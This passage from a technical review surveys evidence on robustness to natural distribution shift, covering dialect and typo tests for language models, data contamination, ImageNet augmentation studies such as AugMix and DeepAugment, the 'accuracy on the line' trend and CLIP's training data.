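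Training on the rewritten answers, a form of augmentation, gave higher VALUE scores than training on ordinary answers for Llama and Gemma, but a lower score for Qwen. GLUE scores for Llama and Gemma rose by about as much, so there is little sign of effective robustness. Indian English is also a different dialect from the one in VALUE.

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, applied similar grammar rules to multiple-choice questions. Converting the questions to Singaporean English lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 87.7% to 84.6% on questions from Google users and from 71.5% to 68.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Their headline figure, a drop of up to 20%, counts only questions the model answered correctly in standard English. On this measure, Gemma-2B lost 21.6 points on MMLU, but over all the questions it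 scored 34.1% in both versions. A model that often guesses will lose some correct answers and gain others whenever the wording changes, and this measure counts only the losses.

Three grammar rules, including using "y'all" for "you", each accounted for at least 45% of the loss on the questions they affected. Pan and colleagues therefore propose training on questions altered by a few important rules, though they did not test this. Real dialect writing may be harder for models, since work they cite found larger losses on African American English written by people.

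In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, adding more examples to the prompt did not make models more robust to typos. Shifts in register and dialect can also combine. According to *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), models trained on varieties such as British or Australian English transfer less well to varieties such as Indian English, especially when detecting sarcasm.

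Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on real requests to chatbots and tested them on requests from later months, other groups of users or other places. For each test, they trained a second model on the same amount of data from the target period, group or place. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers and preferred the second model's in 73% of cases on average, and in 88% when the user group changed. These percentages don't measure falls in accuracy or how much worse the answers were. The second model may also have learned from earlier requests by the same users. Even so, the choice of fine-tuning data evidently still mattered despite pretraining.

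### When the test data may not be new

All these comparisons depend on knowing which text is new to the model. Tweets are clearly out-of-distribution for a classifier trained from scratch on film reviews, but they may not be for a model pretrained on the web. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that many developers keep their training data secret, and that later fine-tuning data can also resemble test tasks. Piccolo and colleagues acknowledge this about their own prompted systems. Other researchers assume that a test is new. Yang, Tab and colleagues did so with product reviews and medical cases in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024).

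Contamination is the presence of test material in training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts both exact copies of test examples and other examples from the same distribution. By this definition, a model trained on many restaurant reviews is contaminated for a test on restaurant reviews, even if its training data included none of the reviews in the test. A developer would welcome that training, but a researcher could no longer describe the model's test accuracy as generalisation to a new domain.

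*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which training on masked, augmented or noisy versions of test examples raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same domain. Removing exact matches from the training data is therefore not enough to prevent contamination. Synthetic training data could have the same problem. When GPT-3.5 generates film reviews to train a small classifier, it may reproduce parts of reviews that are also in the test set, and the resulting improvement would look like a benefit of augmentation.

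Contamination can also exaggerate a loss in accuracy. If a model has memorised a question in standard English, rewriting the question in another dialect changes the grammar and may also prevent the model from recognising it. Pan's experiment cannot separate these two effects. *None of the Others* (2025) describes rewording as a common way to check for memorisation, so the same drop in accuracy can be evidence of memorisation or of difficulty with the dialect.

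Effective robustness is hard to define for such models because nobody outside the developer can tell which test is in-distribution. The problem was milder for Whisper. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the only certain distribution shift for a large language model is one over time, so it has to be tested on text published after its training data was collected. Such tests can show how a model handles new events and vocabulary, but a new film review may still closely resemble thousands of old ones.

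## How the evidence compares with image recognition

The largest studies of natural distribution shift are in image recognition. Many image models were trained on the same dataset, ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of models without differences in training data confounding the results, which is rarely possible in speech or text.

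### Simulated corruptions and new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as special augmentation or training against adversarial attacks, and 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. The synthetic conditions altered existing test images with noise, blur, simulated fog or compression, while the natural ones used unaltered images. The natural test sets included ImageNetV2, which was built by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as possible, and ObjectNet, which shows objects against varied backgrounds and from varied angles.

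Effective robustness to the synthetic corruptions barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Blur and brightness changes predicted robustness to natural shifts better than most corruptions, but training on them gave no substantial effective robustness on new collections of photographs. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on neighbouring video frames, but adversarial training lowered one common network's accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points.

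Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped only slightly. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5. One model trained on 300 times as much data as ImageNet had slightly negative effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues randomly discarded up to 31 of every 32 ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same, so adding more images of the same kind is evidently not enough to improve it.

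### Drawings, real blur and French shops

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that augmentation does not help with natural shifts. They collected 30,000 "renditions" of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, toys and embroidery, and 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. They also trained models to recognise types of shop in North American street photographs and tested them on French ones.

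Two of their augmentations worked best. AugMix combines simple operations, such as moving the image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes each image through a network built for compression or sharpening, after randomly disrupting the network's weights and internal signals. These are the error rates of a standard network, ResNet-50:

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Simulated blur | Real blur | French shops |
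|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 65% | 58.7% | 56.7% |
| Ten times as much labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% | 59% | 54.8% | – |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 62% | 56.9% | 57.4% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 54% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 55% | 54.2% | 59.1% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45% | 51.7% | – |

Combining AugMix and DeepAugment cut error on renditions by nearly 11 percentage points without improving results on ordinary photographs, a clear gain in effective robustness. Taori and colleagues found a similar result for this combination, so the two papers disagree mainly about which shifts to treat as typical. Drawings differ from photographs in texture, which these augmentations disrupt. In the storefront test, where the shift was in architecture, error on French shops was about twice the 27.2% on North American shops, regardless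 of the training method.

The augmentations did not have to imitate drawings to help. A version of DeepAugment that used untrained networks with random weights had an error rate of 57.6% on renditions, about the same as the version that used trained networks. As with SpecAugment, fairly arbitrary damage to the training data seems to have stopped the model from relying too much on one kind of clue.

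Tests on simulated conditions overstated the benefit, as they did for simulated echo in the AMI meetings. The combined augmentations lowered the error by 20 points on simulated blur but only 7 points on real blur.

Altering images too much may remove the benefit of augmentation. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared augmentation methods on corruptions, attacks and changes of domain. Every method that produced some copies close to the original image improved overall robustness, while StyleAug, which produced none, did not. However, Hendrycks and colleagues found that repainting photographs in artistic styles lowered the error on renditions to 58.5%, so heavily altered copies can still help when the test images differ as much from photographs.

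### How closely the alteration matches the shift

Simulated echo gave large gains on real distant recordings because the simulated process is the one that operates in a real room. No similar physical model turns an American shop into a French one. The table compares some of the largest and smallest gains on real shifted data:

| Shift | Alteration in training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss German requests | Random letter changes | 81% |
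| Tissue slides from a new hospital | Varied stain colours | 62% |
| Speech to a Google Home device | Simulated noise and echo | 56% |
| Distant speech, ASpIRE | Simulated noise and echo | 38% |
| Renditions | AugMix and DeepAugment | 17% |
| Real blur | AugMix and DeepAugment | 12% |
| Distant speech, AMI meetings | Simulated echo only | 10% |
| Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin accents | Converted accents | 5% |
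| Reviews from other domains | SSMBA | 3% |
| French shops | AugMix | 2% |

Hospitals stain tissue with the same two dyes but get different colours. Gao and colleagues varied the colours of slide images along the axes of those two dyes, which is close to what differs between laboratories. Accuracy at detecting tumours in a new hospital's slides was 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best earlier method. Their method for wildlife cameras matched the real differences between cameras less closely. They pasted animals onto backgrounds from other cameras that had also photographed the species, and the score on new cameras rose only from 33.3% without augmentation to 36.5%.

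*How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026), a study of robot control, supports the same explanation. It found that random overlays and small shifts of the camera image each helped most with the test condition it most resembled. For one model, overlays raised average success in unfamiliar conditions from 73.9% to 81.7% and shifts raised it to 78.9%, but using both raised it only to 75.9%.

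The AMI result shows that simulating one real process may not be enough, since those recordings differed from headset speech in more than echo. SpecAugment's success on the Thai meetings showed that not all of the gain from simulated rooms comes from realism. The best evidence that realism helps is still Google's experiment with shortened echoes.

Shifts in accent, dialect and topic are a harder test of this argument because nobody can simulate them accurately. If large gains come from matching the process that causes a shift, augmentation should help much less with these.

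The evidence on accent mostly matches that from image recognition. Converted accents are near the bottom of the table. In the few-shot study, synthetic speech removed about a third of the errors on Indian English, but random pronunciation changes worked nearly as well as realistic ones, so accurate simulation can explain little of that gain.

Much of the difference between written Swiss German and standard German is in spelling, which random letter changes crudely simulate. Regularisation probably contributed to the gain on Swiss German as well, so the result is a weaker counterexample than it looks.

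Changes of topic fit the argument best. Back-translation and SSMBA keep the original subject, and they helped little with reviews from other domains.

A change of background may be the nearest equivalent in images to a change of topic. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) placed each object on a background typical of another category. This worked well on a simple test with birds on land and water but less well on harder tasks. *ForAug* (2025), which also controls how objects and backgrounds combine, generally improved robustness to several image shifts, so recombination can be useful even when it doesn't simulate a shift precisely.

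Augmentation is also less likely to make a label wrong in images and speech than in text. In images, the main risk is losing useful information, such as the habitat behind an animal. Text also has the least accurate simulators, which, together with the higher risk of wrong labels, may explain why its gains are usually the smallest.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness assumes that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption with more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹ (the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution), which has nearly the same effect as the logit.

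The points fell almost exactly on a straight line for many shifts. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the network's size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. Two categories form round clouds of points with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

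Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift)

The approximation improves as the number of input dimensions grows. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to 82% and one with 95% drops to 88%. Pretraining can lift a model above this line if the pretraining data contains information about the direction of the shift. In practice, pretraining on ImageNet changed the relation for wildlife camera images but not for satellite images.

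Some shifts did not follow the pattern. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95%. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to each pixel of small photographs, R² was 0.44. It was 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

These exceptions resemble channel changes in speech, and they include the shift on which Gao and colleagues reported their largest gain. If equally accurate models differ widely after a shift, training can evidently improve robustness without improving ordinary accuracy. Strong augmentation reduced this variation on tissue slides. Distant speech may be similar, since the 24 recognisers in FFASR had nearly equal error rates close to the microphone and very different ones at a distance.

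The evidence from speech and text is mixed. Among Baranger and Maison's spoken-command models, accuracy on clean speech predicted accuracy in noise better than it predicted accuracy with new speakers. In the BOSS text benchmark, the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance was linear for sentiment analysis but curved or V-shaped for some other tasks.

Even in image recognition, an overall linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets and found groups of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks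 with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) attributes the linear trends to tests that do not change the misleading clues models rely on.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the usual positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. This could be a particular problem for text augmentation, because careless edits leave training examples with the wrong labels.

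### What diverse data contains

The strongest case for diverse data in image recognition is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP loses about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated whether this smaller loss came from the amount of data, its variety, the captions, the written prompts used in testing or the training objective.

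"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness. It recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then compared a model trained on the photographs with this text to one trained on the same photographs with category labels. For a given accuracy on ImageNet, the two models had roughly the same accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

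They then trained a network without a language model on 15 million more varied Flickr photographs. It first learned to match altered copies of the same image, then learned categories from 1.7 million photographs whose captions each named exactly one category. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. The two models had similar effective robustness. Related methods that matched altered copies of ImageNet photographs brought little or no effective robustness, so the variety of the photographs mattered more than the alterations.

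But "diverse" can simply mean that the training set already contains the test domain. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, built a classifier to separate photographs from renditions in a large web collection. They then trained CLIP models on equally large sets with and without renditions:

| 57 million training images | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, renditions |
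|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

An estimated 8% to 14% of the random images were renditions, and many others had elements of both photographs and renditions. Adding photographs helped a little with renditions, but adding a small number of renditions helped far more. This agrees with the Dutch speech experiment, where adding non-native speakers halved the error on non-native speech. A similar test of Whisper would be to remove one accent from its training audio while keeping the number of hours fixed.

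Web data has also made some older tests less informative. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note that web images already include blur and compression, so these corruptions are no longer new to many models. They designed six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other pictures. These were much harder for models on average, but the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers. Familiarity with the test domain therefore cannot fully explain how well web-trained models perform.

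The training method can also affect robustness. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which uses images with generated changes such as snow and cartoon style, a larger labelled training set improved robustness, but self-supervised pretraining (learning without labels) on the same amount of data improved it more.

Whether extra data or augmentation helps more depends on the shift. For a larger network, Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix and DeepAugment with pretraining on a billion Instagram images. Pretraining cut the error on renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%, probably in part because Instagram contains many renditions, while augmentation cut it to 47.9%. Augmentation did better on simulated corruptions, lowering a combined error score from 66.7 to 44.5, compared with 51.7 for pretraining.

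The speech results are similarly divided. On ASpIRE, simulated noise and echo appeared to help more than additional clean speech, but on the Thai meetings, real distant recordings worked better than simulation. Diverse data has a clearer advantage in text, where switching from BERT to RoBERTa helped much more than augmenting BERT's training examples.

### Different test beds and scores

Researchers have rarely trained hundreds of speech or text models on the same data. Baranger and Maison's 40 models recognised only single words, and comparisons of large recognisers usually include models trained on different data. Researchers can measure how much an augmentation lowers the error on shifted speech, but without a reliable trend line they often cannot calculate its effective robustness.

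Word error rate (WER) also suits the logit scale less well than image accuracy does. WER can exceed 100%, which makes 1 − WER negative and its logit undefined. When WER is close to zero, the logit exaggerates small differences. Suppose a trend line with a slope of 1 on logit axes predicts 20% WER on distant speech for a recogniser with 2% on clean speech. It would predict 27.5% for a recogniser with 3%. A few errors in the reference transcripts, or a different rule for writing numbers, could therefore change the predicted error by several points. A one-point difference would change the prediction much less at ImageNet accuracies near 75%.

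Speech and image recognition also differ in the best result achievable under distribution shift. Taori and colleagues chose natural image tests with carefully checked labels, and people are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original ImageNet. Distance and noise can make speech hard for people to understand too, so even an ideal recogniser might have a higher error rate on distant speech than on close speech.
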